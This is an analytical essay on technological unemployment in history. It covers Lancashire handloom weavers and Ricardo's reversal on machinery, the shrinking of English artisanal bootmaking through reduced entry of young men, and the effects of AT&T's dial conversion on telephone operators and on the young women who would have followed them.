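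There were still as many hand weavers in 1831 as in 1820, even though factory workers now earned more. One reason is that weavers disliked the mills. The historian E. P. Thompson stressed that a weaving family worked together, ate when it chose and could talk and sing at the loom, whereas going into a mill meant becoming a servant. But Acemoglu and Johnson point out that the mills did not offer enough jobs, and that owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. No other industry nearby was booming. A coal miner's daily pay, for example, was about the same in 1822 as in 1800.

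Young weavers left the trade first. W. E. Hickson, an assistant commissioner on a government inquiry into the weavers, wrote in 1840 that the young men were either earning better wages or abandoning the trade. Cunningham quotes him in *The Industrial Revolution*. Hickson most pitied the old weavers, who had held on in hope of better times. They now had failing sight and barely enough strength to throw the shuttle, and their children had married and moved away, leaving them with nobody to help.

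In east Lancashire, the depression of 1825–27 tore apart the handloom weavers' way of life, which never fully recovered, according to the Open University's *Alas Poor Weavers*. Across Britain, the number of handloom weavers held up for a few more years, then fell from 240,000 in 1831 to 53,000 in 1847, a drop of 78 per cent. If every weaver worked for forty years and nobody joined after 1831, retirement would have removed about 40 per cent of them by 1847. Early deaths would have removed more, but hardly enough to account for the rest, so many weavers must have left the trade in the middle of their working lives.

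Where the weavers went is less clear. Those who already worked at handlooms in factories seem to have moved to power looms fairly easily. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* distinguishes them from the cottage weavers, who bore most of the distress. Many of the cottage weavers' children probably went into the mills, but the cotton industry did not take in everyone it displaced. It employed 427,000 factory workers and hand weavers in 1831, 371,000 in 1850 and 455,000 in 1862, so for about two decades some of the weavers or their children had to find work outside cotton.

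### Petitions, strikes and the vote

The weavers tried to get Parliament to protect their pay. According to a petition in *The Industrial Revolution*, a law for settling disputes between masters and workmen proved easy to evade, and the weavers asked for changes to it in 1802, 1803 and 1804. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to join together to raise wages. After the strike of 1813, the authorities jailed strikers, and attempts to have the state regulate wages ended. Acemoglu and Johnson cite reports that factory owners also agreed among themselves not to hire workers who had left another mill in the area, but the government did not enforce the laws against the owners.

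Fewer than 10 per cent of men could vote before 1832, and almost no weavers were among them. As Parliament kept refusing to act on wages, weavers joined the campaign to change who elected it. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in St Peter's Field in Manchester to demand reform, and cavalry broke up the meeting by force, killing people in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. In April 1826, during a severe depression, weavers in east Lancashire rose up and smashed power looms.

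MPs often expressed sympathy but offered no help. When William Huskisson presented a petition from the Manchester cotton weavers, Hansard recorded that he was sorry for their distress but saw no immediate means of relieving it. In 1830 some 4,600 Glasgow weavers reported that a family cleared at most 4 shillings for 96 hours of work, and blamed population growth and machinery. According to Hansard, the MP who presented their petition said the House had no control over these causes. The 1832 Reform Act gave more of a voice to factory owners than to the people their machines were displacing.

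However, a legal minimum wage, the weavers' main demand, probably would not have saved their trade. It would have raised the price of handwoven cloth, and in Allen's model a higher price makes slower power looms profitable. A minimum wage would therefore probably have brought the mills sooner unless Parliament had also restricted the machines. Relief payments or help moving to other work would not have had this drawback.

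### Ricardo's reversal

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of his day, entered Parliament in 1819. On 16 December that year, the House of Commons debated whether to examine the mill owner Robert Owen's plan to settle the poor in cooperative villages. Hansard reports Ricardo as saying in the debate that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labour". If manufacturers made too much cotton cloth, he said, they would move their capital to something else.

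Two years later Ricardo publicly withdrew this opinion in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. The chapter begins with his old argument that if a machine quadruples the output of stockings and demand only doubles, some stocking-makers lose their jobs, but the capital that paid them still exists, so its owner will use it to hire people to make something else. Ricardo now thought this was a mistake, because building the machine can use up the capital that paid the workers.

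Ricardo's example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is for wages. Each year the workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of this as profit and uses the rest to pay the workers the next year. One year he sets half of them to building a machine.

| | Before | Year the machine is built | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
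| Food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | – | £7,500 | – |
| Capitalist's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

The capitalist is as rich as before and makes the same profit, so he has no reason to mind that total output has halved, but he can employ less than half as many people. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error". In a private letter of June 1821, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he added that there would be no demand for labour if machinery could do all the work that labour then did.

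The end of the chapter is more reassuring, and some historians read the whole chapter that way. Ricardo explained that he had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but that real machines arrive gradually and are mostly paid for with new savings, not with capital that already pays wages. Cheaper goods also let capitalists save more, and he expected these savings soon to restore the demand for labour. He opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain. Mokyr and colleagues interpret him as saying that higher productivity eventually raises saving and with it the demand for labour. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the economist Nassau Senior argued that machinery could lower general wages only if building it took labour away from making goods for workers, or if the machine itself consumed such goods and used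 up more than it produced. Ricardo's own example of the second case was replacing farm workers with horses, which eat what the men would have eaten.

Ricardo's remarks in 1823 make the reassuring reading hard to accept in full. Stockport handloom weavers had petitioned for a minimum wage, and one MP replied that wages were higher where there was machinery. According to Hansard, Ricardo answered that machinery harmed "the working classes generally", not just workers in one trade, by throwing more labour on to the market. Yet he opposed any law against it, and he advised workers to improve their position through prudence, by which he meant keeping down the supply of labour. He seems to have believed that machinery could hurt workers as a class for some time, but that stopping it would hurt them more.

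Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind. He had rejected a similar argument from the economist John Barton in 1817, and from 1819 he sat on the committee on the Poor Laws, where he heard how many people could not live on their wages. This is plausible, but nobody has found a statement from him confirming it, and his chapter on machinery does not mention handloom weavers. His theory does not explain what happened to them very well either. At the £45 or so per loom that Allen's model mill cost, all the power looms of 1820 represented about £640,000, while hand weavers earned something like £5 million a year. Too little capital had moved into looms to explain the weavers' low pay. The chapter also mentions another cause of low pay in those years, which is that soldiers and sailors lose their jobs when a war ends and their competition for work lowers wages.

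### Whether weaving jobs disappeared

The handloom weavers' fate seems to contradict Bessen's weaving example, in which jobs grew even though machines removed 98 per cent of the labour in a yard of cloth. For jobs to grow, people had to buy more than fifty times as much cloth. His research is on American mills, but demand also grew in Britain, where imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds a year in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s.

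In a power-loom mill, workers still had to replace empty shuttles, watch for faults and mend broken threads. Bessen (2012), in *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?*, found that much of the growth in output per hour came from workers becoming better at these tasks and needing less time to watch each loom. Changes in the cost of labour relative to machinery explain little of that growth. This is consistent with Allen, who was asking why the power loom came into use.

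British figures support Bessen if hand and factory weavers are counted together. There were 108,000 in 1788, 251,000 in 1820 and 296,000 in 1831. After 1833 Wood's table no longer separates weavers from spinners in the factories, but it gives 452,000 factory workers in 1862. If only a quarter of them were weavers, there were more weavers than in 1788. There were as many as in 1831 only if nearly two thirds of them were weavers, so the number in Britain may well have fallen after 1831.

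Employers and workers, however, treated handloom weaving and power-loom weaving as different jobs. The hand weaver worked at home, set his own hours and was usually a man. The power-loom weaver worked in a mill for 12 hours or more at the owner's pace and was usually a woman or a child. Their wages also differed and moved in opposite directions. A census that listed jobs as people understood them would have counted the two separately, and its count of cotton handloom weavers would have fallen from 240,000 to 3,000 in about thirty years. The growth in mill jobs did little for a fifty-year-old handloom weaver in Padiham, though it may have given his daughter a wage.

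## 1851–1911: English bootmaking shrinks as young men stop entering the trade

Most cotton handloom weavers had left their trade by 1850, too early for a series of censuses to show how they left. English bootmaking mechanised between 1851 and 1911, when people had to describe their work at every census. Historians can use those records to study whether bootmakers lost their jobs or stayed in them until they grew old.

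In 1851 about 220,000 people in England made boots and shoes, according to an account of Hillary Vipond's research in the newsletter Platypus Economics. Bootmaking was the country's fifth-largest occupation and employed about one worker in thirty.

### From the workbench to the factory

Shoemakers, once called cordwainers, were usually men. To make a boot by hand, they cut and shaped the leather, stitched the upper together, attached the sole and finished the boot. Some knew the whole craft, while others did only part of it. Binders, usually women, sewed the pieces of the upper together. According to a short history by Bradshaw and Lloyd, shoemakers chose their own days and hours, and often worked on Sunday and took Monday off.

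Parts of bootmaking changed before the sewing machine arrived. In 1847 pegged footwear came to England from America, with wooden pegs that swelled in the wet and kept water out. According to Rushden Hearts and Soles, a local history site for a Northamptonshire shoe town, it rapidly replaced much of the cheaper hand-sewn footwear. Other makers riveted the sole through the upper to the insole. Some manufacturers were also selling wholesale by then. British History Online's *The City of Leicester* finds no wholesale manufacturers in the town in 1828 but at least two by 1835.

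The Singer sewing machine mechanised the stitching of uppers in the United States in 1852. Organised workers kept it out of England in 1855, but English shoemakers were using it by 1858. Workers with the machine could make more than four times as much as those using the old methods. Once uppers were made faster, the other steps held up production, which gave employers a reason to mechanise those too. A later machine, the McKay stitcher, sewed on soles. Cockriel's 2024 thesis on American shoemakers maps the counties that were using it by 1870.

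When the first machines reached Northampton in 1857, the town's shoemakers feared massive unemployment and expected that anyone who kept a job would have to work in a factory. In at least one district, thousands went on strike for more than a year. The move into factories did come, but it took decades. St John (2025), in *Work Effort and the Shoe Trade*, finds that employers were at first reluctant to bring workers into central workshops, but began to do so from the 1870s as the trade union pressed for it and machinery spread.

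The factories needed machinists, riveters and machine operators, as well as foremen, managers, clerks and accountants. Sewing machinists did the binders' work by machine and, like the binders, were mostly women.

### Counting the jobs inside one trade

Vipond (2022) found a way to see these changes in census records that earlier researchers had used only in summary. *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain* explains that the census office received hundreds of thousands of different descriptions of people's work in 1851. It could not analyse them all, so its clerks sorted each person into one of about 800 industries, and most later research has used those categories.

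A modern project to digitise the censuses also kept the original wording. Vipond used this text to identify the task each person did. For example, the method separates "cordwainer", "boot and shoe binder" and "boot & shoe rivetter", which the clerks had all given the code for bootmaker, 663. It keeps enough task names to cover at least 95 per cent of the people in each industry, giving about 15,000 categories instead of 800.

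The 2026 paper, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reproduces, uses more than 170 million individual records from the censuses of 1851 to 1911, in which the same person can appear several times. In bootmaking, 152,000 artisanal jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs were created, a net loss of 8,000. This fits the fall in the whole trade from about 220,000 to 213,000. A researcher using only code 663 would see almost no change, although about two thirds of the old craft jobs had gone.

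The count of lost jobs depends on people describing the same work in the same way for sixty years. The official report on the 1901 census, reproduced in PastPlace's *Occupations (2)*, warned that comparing occupations across censuses carried "many risks of error". Some arose because the census office changed its categories, and others because people changed how they filled in the form. Working from the original wording avoids the first problem but not the second. A man who called himself a cordwainer in 1851 may have done the same work as his son who called himself a boot maker in 1881, so some of the 152,000 jobs may have changed only their names. This is less of a worry for binders and sewing machinists, whose titles describe different ways of working.

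### Why the total held up

Platypus Economics explains the steady total mainly by price, arguing that machines made boots cheaper and so people bought more of them. That is the second step of the transformation argument, but population growth probably mattered more. If the 144,000 people in the new jobs each made four times as many boots as a hand worker, and the other 69,000 worked as before, total output would have risen to nearly three times its 1851 level. England's population doubled over the same period, so output per person would have risen by only about half.

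This estimate is rough, because it ignores foreign trade and because clerks and foremen made no boots. Still, it suggests that cheap boots alone would not have saved the jobs. If the population had stayed the same and each person had bought as many boots as they did in 1911, the trade would have needed only about half as many workers.

### Lost jobs without dismissals

Hillary Vipond's *A Shoemaker's Tale* (2020) gave a preliminary estimate that about 30,000 women experienced technological unemployment and 110,000 men "labour displacement". By 2026 she had concluded that existing bootmakers were rarely displaced, and that the artisanal trade shrank because young men stopped entering it. Her LSE profile page describes this as a collapse in the entry rates of young workers.

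The two versions agree fairly closely on how many jobs disappeared, with 140,000 people in the 2020 estimate and 152,000 jobs in the later paper. They differ on what happened to the people who held those jobs. If the number of cordwainers falls by 1,000 between two censuses, employers may have dismissed 1,000 men, or 1,000 may have retired or died without being replaced.

Workers' ages can separate the two explanations. If machines pushed out men in mid-career, there should be far fewer 40-year-olds in the trade at one census than there were 30-year-olds ten years earlier. If young men stayed away, the older groups should stay about the same size while the youngest shrinks. Vipond's reading probably changed because her later finding is about who entered the trade, which a count of jobs cannot show.

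### How fast a trade can shrink through retirement

If a working life lasts forty years, about 2.5 per cent of workers leave each year because of age. An occupation that nobody joins can therefore shrink by about that much a year without anyone losing a job.

If nobody joins a trade and 2.5 per cent of the remaining workers leave each year, the share left after *t* years is e^(−0.025*t*), which reaches one half after about 28 years. If workers' ages are instead spread evenly at the start, one fortieth of the original number retires each year, and half have gone after 20 years. The second decline is faster because the workforce gets older, so a growing share of those who remain retires each year.

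| Years since the last entrant | Share left at a steady 2.5% a year | Share left if ages were evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 75% |
| 20 | 61% | 50% |
| 28 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 37% | 0% |

If nearly all 220,000 bootmakers of 1851 were artisans, about 68,000 artisanal jobs remained in 1911. That is an average fall of 2 per cent a year, slightly less than retirement alone could have produced. By the same calculation, the number of handloom weavers fell by about 9 per cent a year between 1831 and 1847. The number of artisan bootmakers may have fallen faster in some periods, though, and in any decade when it fell by more than about a quarter, some probably left before old age. Deaths and moves to better jobs would also have allowed a faster decline without dismissals.

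The old trade must have kept recruiting, since almost everyone who worked in it in 1851 would have retired or died by 1911. If careers lasted forty years, a trade of 220,000 would need 5,500 recruits a year to stay the same size, and one of 68,000 would need 1,700. The 144,000 new jobs would have needed another 3,600. So by the end of the period, the industry could take in nearly as many young people as before, but about two thirds of them would have gone into the new occupations.

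Vipond told Platypus Economics that older workers got through the change in large part because it was slow, and that a faster change under AI could make this much harder. American telephone operators faced a more abrupt change when automatic exchanges replaced them. Generative AI may already be reducing the entry of young workers, as happened in bootmaking. A working paper by Magnus Lodefalk and colleagues, summarised by ProMarket, finds slower hiring of the youngest workers but little evidence of fewer jobs overall.

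Mechanisation was slow partly because engineers needed time to improve the machines, but also because organised workers delayed the sewing machine and employers put off building workshops. St John also finds that workers kept a good deal of control over how hard they worked, and that unions limited output partly to protect employment. As a result, British productivity was lower than it might have been, and lower than in the United States. These delays and limits on output probably gave older shoemakers more time in the trade.

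### Binders, older men and the wrong town

The evidence that incumbents kept their jobs is weaker for women than for men. The 2026 abstract attributes the decline to young men not entering the trade, which does not explain the loss of binders. Vipond's 2020 figures show that nearly every county lost 90 per cent of its binders after the sewing machine arrived. Even if this took until 1911, the number of binders fell by an average of more than 4 per cent a year. Vipond described the drop as precipitous, which suggests that much of it came sooner.

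This fall could still have involved few dismissals if women did not stay in the trade for long. If a typical binder worked for ten years and then stopped, perhaps when she married, about 10 per cent would have left each year anyway. But if many were married women or widows who relied on binding for decades, many would have lost their income in a fall this fast. A census is also most likely to miss binders who worked at home between other tasks. The earlier estimate of 30,000 unemployed women could therefore be too high or too low, and we can't tell which from the finding about young men.

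Older men seem to have been more likely to keep their work. Vipond credits slow adoption and persistent demand, which would have let a cordwainer go on using his old skills. But the censuses did not record earnings, so they cannot show whether the men who kept their trade became poorer. The handloom weavers of Padiham were nearly all employed in 1833 and were still desperately poor. A shoemaker of fifty may likewise have had to cut his prices to compete with factory boots, while the census still listed him as a bootmaker.

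Hand bootmakers worked all over England, and there were binders from the Midlands down to Devon, but nearly half of the new jobs were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, which each gained more than 30,000 bootmakers. A binder in Devon could perhaps have learned to use a sewing machine, but she would probably have had to move to the Midlands for a job using one. That would have been hard for a married woman whose husband worked locally. In 2020 Vipond was still asking whether women were as likely as men to migrate, and whether age and marriage made a difference.

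The same geography affected young men who never entered the trade. A boy in Northampton could work in a shoe factory instead of learning to make boots by hand, but a boy in a Devon village would have had to leave home to do so, and the local shoemaker had less reason to take him on. He might have found a better or worse job in another trade. No count of displaced bootmakers would include him, because he never became one.

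## 1920–1940: American telephone operators

English bootmaking shrank over sixty years, but an American telephone company that had prepared the equipment could stop needing most of a city's operators within a few minutes. Around 1920 nearly every call in the United States still went through an operator, usually a young woman, who connected the two lines by hand. By 1940, 60 per cent of the telephones in the system of AT&T, the company that dominated the industry, had dials, which let callers make local calls without an operator.

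Each customer's line ran to a switchboard at the local exchange. When a light showed that a caller was waiting, an "A" operator took the request. Sometimes she could connect the two lines herself, but she usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other party and completed the connection. At busy times an "A" operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000, about one every four seconds. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that the "A" operator also timed calls and wrote billing tickets. Other operators handled long-distance calls, looked up numbers or dealt with faults.

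The companies chose operators carefully. They wanted women with good eyesight, a pleasing voice and clear handwriting, and preferred girls who lived with their families. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. The job paid better than factory work, but it was tiring, and by AT&T's own figures up to 40 per cent of operators left each year.

In 1920 telephone operators made up about 2 per cent of all American working women, and 4 per cent of the nearly three million young, white, American-born women in work. Turnover was high, so far more women held the job at some point in their lives. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, estimate that nearly 14 per cent of white, American-born women born around 1900 did.

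### How the dial replaced the switchboard

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented an automatic switch in 1889, reportedly because the local operator, a rival undertaker's wife, was diverting his calls. In later versions the customer's telephone had a dial, and each turn sent electrical pulses to the exchange. The pulses moved a series of selectors that completed a circuit between the two telephones. Some of the operator's work went to the machine and some to the caller, who now had to look up the number and dial it.

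Strowger offered his system to AT&T's Bell companies, which did not reply. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, their managers valued the flexibility of human operators and disliked giving customers more to do. AT&T began testing automatic equipment in 1902 and found that it neither saved money nor improved service. In 1917 its engineers finally recommended the machines for large cities, where they expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators. AT&T's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

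Each conversion took two or three years to prepare. The local company had to get approval from the regulator, install the switches, hand out new telephones and print new directories. Then its engineers cut the wires to the old switchboards and connected the telephone lines to the new switches.

The machines took over the whole task of connecting local calls, but companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. This work was harder, and companies preferred older and more experienced women for it. Census figures that Feigenbaum and Gross compiled show how the occupation changed.

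| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| Share who were white, American-born women aged 16–25 | 72% | 69% | 59% | 28% |
| Share married | 8% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Switchboard operators in other industries | 2,400 | 5,700 | 22,800 | 41,200 |

Between 1930 and 1940 the number of operators in the telephone industry fell by only 16 per cent. The number of young, white, American-born women among them fell much more, from about 108,000 to 42,000 (the first two rows multiplied together). The number of other operators, mostly older women, rose from about 74,000 to 110,000.

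The occupation then grew again. *Telephone Operators*, an entry in ETHW, an online history of engineering, puts the peak at more than 350,000 operators at AT&T in the late 1940s, when most of the company's telephones already had dials. Wartime limits on copper had stopped new conversions to dial, and Americans were probably making many more of the calls that still needed an operator. Someone looking only at the national total could conclude that the dial had not harmed operators.

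### Why AT&T took until 1978 to finish

In 1940 Congress heard a warning that machines would take over telephone service completely within a few years. AT&T replaced its last manual exchange on 4 June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island off California, 38 years after the warning and 89 years after Strowger's invention.

AT&T had money, skilled engineers and its own factory for telephone equipment, so Feigenbaum and Gross looked inside its business for the cause of its slow automation. The company had arranged nearly everything around the operator. Its telephones had no dials. Customers asked for a number by giving the name of an exchange and four digits, and nobody could enter a name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T printed letters beside the numbers so callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name. It also had to find ways to time calls, bill customers and help people who dialled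 wrongly without relying on operators as before. Some exchanges needed new buildings. Customers had to learn to dial from newspapers, films and demonstrations, and some resented having to do it.

Feigenbaum and Gross describe the problem with a model. A firm carries out several activities, such as billing and customer service. Each consists of a task of its own and a task that all the activities share, which at AT&T was call switching. The cost of one activity is

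1 − *m* × α/2 − β,

where *m* is the number of these two tasks that a machine does (0, 1 or 2) and α/2 is the saving from automating one of them. The firm saves β only if it does both tasks the same way, either by hand or by machine.

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. Doing everything by hand costs 0.85 and automating both tasks costs 0.65. If the firm automates only the shared task, switching, it loses the saving of 0.15 and the cost rises to 0.90. Automating switching alone therefore raises the cost whenever β is greater than α/2. Full automation is cheaper to run, but the firm has to buy a machine for every activity as well as one for switching. It may reasonably wait until the machines improve or its market grows.

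The model fits what AT&T had to do, but it does not show how many years of delay each obstacle caused. For much of the first thirty years the machines were no better than operators, which would have been reason enough to wait. The changes in staffing do support the idea that conversion affected the whole business. After a city converted, the number of operators fell by nearly half and total employment in the local telephone industry fell by about 30 per cent, while the number of clerks, mechanics and managers rose.

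City size largely explains the later delay. *Q* customers have *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 100 customers have 4,950 and 45,000 have just over a billion. Operators in large cities had to reach more switchboard positions and pass calls through more hands. If the cost of connecting calls by hand grows roughly with the square of the number of customers, as the economists assume, a city ten times as large saves about a hundred times as much by converting. By 1940 AT&T or another company had at least partly converted 98 per cent of the fifty largest cities in the economists' sample, 79 per cent of the next fifty, 31 per cent of those ranked from 101 to 500, and 7 per cent of smaller places. Santa Catalina had about 2,000 residents when it converted.

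AT&T was a regulated monopoly, but its slowness is unlikely to have come from something peculiar to the company, because state-run telephone services also took decades to automate. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and in Australia the same process ran from 1912 to 1991. Weak competition may still have had an effect, since the state services also had few competitors.

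### Wages, unions and the decision to convert

Allen argued that handloom weavers' high pay made the power loom worth inventing. AT&T's managers likewise complained of rising wages and a shortage of suitable women. In 1930 one writer on the company's operations expected that, if it kept growing at the same rate, it would soon need most of the young women in American cities. But Feigenbaum and Gross find that cities where more young women already had jobs did not convert to dial sooner. The company's growth and the difficulty of connecting calls by hand in a large network seem to have mattered more than competition from other employers.

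In 1919 operators in Massachusetts walked out and brought business in New England to a standstill. The telephone company agreed to their demands within a week, according to Mass Moments' *Telephone Operators Strike*. Fear of strikes may have brought forward the switch to machines in some cities, but it doesn't explain the general pattern. Cities where operators had a union by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have converted by 1940, after allowing for their size and other characteristics. But population explained far more than unions did, and cities that had seen a strike were not clearly more likely to convert. Company unions also replaced independent ones in the early 1920s.

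### Following women who changed their names

In their 2024 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Feigenbaum and Gross examine how conversion affected the operators who lost their work and the young women who would have become operators later. They dated the conversions using AT&T's records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, since local papers had to tell readers when to start dialling. They concentrate on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 converted before the 1940 census. Small cities normally converted all at once, while larger cities usually converted one exchange at a time.

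Similar cities sometimes converted many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not get them until March 1939. This let the economists compare how a city changed after conversion with how cities of similar size that still had operators changed over the same years.

Following individual operators was harder because researchers usually match people between censuses by name, age and birthplace, and most women took a new surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of Daisy Fay, from *The Great Gatsby*, whom such a search would miss after she married Tom Buchanan. They instead used FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach old records to their relatives. A descendant who knows that Daisy Fay became Daisy Buchanan may already have linked both census entries to her.

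In this way they followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They matched about three quarters of the operators with an average of nearly five other working women each, who lived in the same neighbourhood, were of similar age, and had the same race and marital status.

The economists linked only about 17 per cent of the operators in the 1920 group and 18 per cent in the 1930 group. People mostly create pages for their own ancestors, so women who never had children are probably less likely to appear. Some of them would have spent their whole lives in the job and had the most to lose. The economists gave more weight to the kinds of women the method tended to miss, and found that a city's conversion did not affect the chance of linking its operators. But weighting corrects only for characteristics the census recorded, so the study may still understate the losses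 of career operators.

### What happened to the operators

Ten years later, women who had been operators in a city that converted were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone-company operators than they would have been without conversion. Many operators left the job even in cities that kept their switchboards, where former operators were only about 24 points more likely than their matched neighbours to be doing this work a decade later. Conversion reduced that gap by about a third.

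The results differ by age at the first census. The table gives the economists' estimates from their strictest comparison, which is between each operator and her own matched neighbours. Brackets mark estimates they cannot distinguish from zero.

| Effect of conversion, ten years later | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 | Aged 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being a telephone-company operator | −5 points | −8 points | −12 points |
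| Chance of being in paid work | (−3 points) | (−3 points) | −7.5 points |
| Typical pay in her occupation, if working | −6% | −6% | (−3%) |

Older operators had the most to lose because they were the ones likely to stay in the job. Among those over 25, leaving paid work accounts for more than half of the displacement. Operators, especially those over 20, also became slightly more likely to move away, though some of the estimates are imprecise. This is surprising because few people at the time expected women to have long careers. There is weak evidence that unmarried operators over 25 became more likely to marry, and none that younger ones did.

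Few operators found similar work. Conversion raised their chance of having another job in the telephone industry by about one percentage point and had no clear effect on their chance of running a switchboard elsewhere. ETHW reports that many operators moved to switchboards in office buildings. Those jobs multiplied, as the census figures show, but other people filled most of them.

Across all ages, operators who kept working after their city converted were in occupations that paid 5 to 6 per cent less than they would otherwise have had. In unconverted cities, operators who were still working typically had jobs that paid about 8 per cent more than those of similar women nearby. In converted cities, that advantage fell to about 2 per cent. Displaced operators who kept working therefore lost most of their pay advantage, but they did not end up in worse-paid occupations than similar women nearby.

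These pay figures are women's typical earnings in each occupation in 1940, because the census did not ask about earnings before then. A former operator who started at the bottom of a new trade counts as earning that trade's typical wage, so her actual loss was probably larger.

A census taken every ten years also misses what happened in between. In 1933 the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor published a report by Ethel Best, who had surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, some of them at exchanges in other cities. Another 33 worked elsewhere:

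- ten in shops
- eight in offices
- seven on private switchboards
- four in factories
- the rest as waitresses, nurses or beauticians, among other jobs

The remaining 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterwards. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find jobs for them.

The survey suggests that the first year was harder than the ten-year results indicate. It covered only 78 women in two cities, so it cannot represent the whole country, and the Depression may have made things worse for them. But the census would not show the harm to a woman who was out of work for eight months in 1931 and had an ordinary job by 1940.

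### The young women who came after

In the converted cities, the number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent almost immediately and did not recover. This eliminated nearly 2 per cent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women. Because turnover among operators was high, the economists think that as many as 10 to 15 per cent of the women in the most affected age groups may have lost a chance at an entry-level job.

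Yet the share of these young women in paid work did not fall, nor did more of them stay at school or marry. The estimated change in employment is 0.03 percentage points, against a loss of operator jobs equal to 0.66 points, so the best estimate is that other work replaced all the lost jobs. But the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about −0.8 to +0.9 points, and the data cannot quite exclude the possibility that nothing replaced them.

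The economists can also see which jobs grew. The next table shows changes in the share of working women in each occupation, in percentage points. Brackets again mark results that could be due to chance.

| Occupation | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | (+0.49) | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlour workers | (+0.12) | (+0.11) |

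The share of the whole group aged 16 to 25 in restaurant work rose by 0.8 percentage points. It would have risen by only about 0.06 points if the would-be operators had spread across existing jobs in proportion to the number of people in each.

The youngest women fared worst after the change. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), an early summary of the research, reports that working women aged 19 to 22 had jobs that paid about as well as before, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to have lower-paid ones. Girls in the younger group who might have become operators were more likely to wait tables, and the typical pay in that group's occupations fell by about 2 per cent.

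Young people also went into different work instead of English bootmaking, but most of the older bootmakers stayed in their trade, whereas older operators in converted cities lost theirs. Customers could go on buying handmade boots for decades, but in most cities an operator had only one possible employer. Once that employer switched to dial, no one there would pay her to connect a local call.

### Where the new jobs came from

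To check whether young women had kept their employment by accepting lower pay, Feigenbaum and Gross used the 1940 census, the first to record wages. They compared young women in cities that had converted shortly before 1939, the year the wages refer to, with young women in cities that converted shortly after. They also compared young women with older women and with men. They found no consistent sign of lower wages, either overall or in the occupations that grew.

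This test is weak, because it rests on only 72 conversions and could not have detected a wage change of less than about 10 per cent. If employers hire 0.5 per cent more workers for every 1 per cent fall in wages, finding places for an extra 2 per cent of workers would take a wage cut of about 4 per cent, which is too small for the test to detect. Lower wages may therefore explain some of the extra hiring.

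Cheaper or better telephone service is a less likely explanation. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after conversion, citing the cost of the equipment, whereas under the transformation argument the machine should have lowered the price of calls and the savings should have created demand elsewhere. The economists calculate that dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone a year. Telephone companies did not hire more young women for other jobs. The number of electricians, car mechanics and truck drivers did not change at the same time as the conversions, so the conversions do not seem to have coincided with the spread of electricity or motor vehicles.

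The would-be operators also do not seem to have pushed other people out of the occupations they entered. Young, white, American-born women did not increase their share of the jobs there, so other groups must have gained jobs too.

The remaining explanation is that employers found new work for young women once the telephone company hired fewer of them. The best evidence is for typists and secretaries, whose numbers grew after conversion mostly in local industries that had not employed such workers before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, for instance, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period. The economists suggest that lawyers and doctors may have wanted such staff earlier but could not compete with the telephone company for them.

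This account is plausible, but the economists reach it partly by ruling out others, and their evidence covers only part of the growth. They found no similar movement into new industries among restaurant workers, who made up the larger part of the increase. The account gets some support from an earlier version of the study, in which Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) report that advertisements for the growing occupations became more common after conversion. This suggests that employers were looking for workers, not just taking in those who turned up.

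In some places, other jobs did not make up for those lost to conversion. Young women's employment fell after conversion where the Depression had hit hardest, and it fell further where the slump had been worse. Conversion also did more harm in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, where factories mostly employed men and there were probably fewer office jobs for typists.

### What the operators' case can tell us about larger changes

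The study compares cities that had converted to dial with cities that had not, so it would largely miss any effect the dial had on young women's wages across the whole country. Displaced operators could also move to cities that still had switchboards, and some went back to work for the telephone company at exchanges elsewhere. Such moves became harder as more of the network converted. If every city had converted in the same year, the women could not have found operator jobs elsewhere, and far more of them would have needed other work at once.

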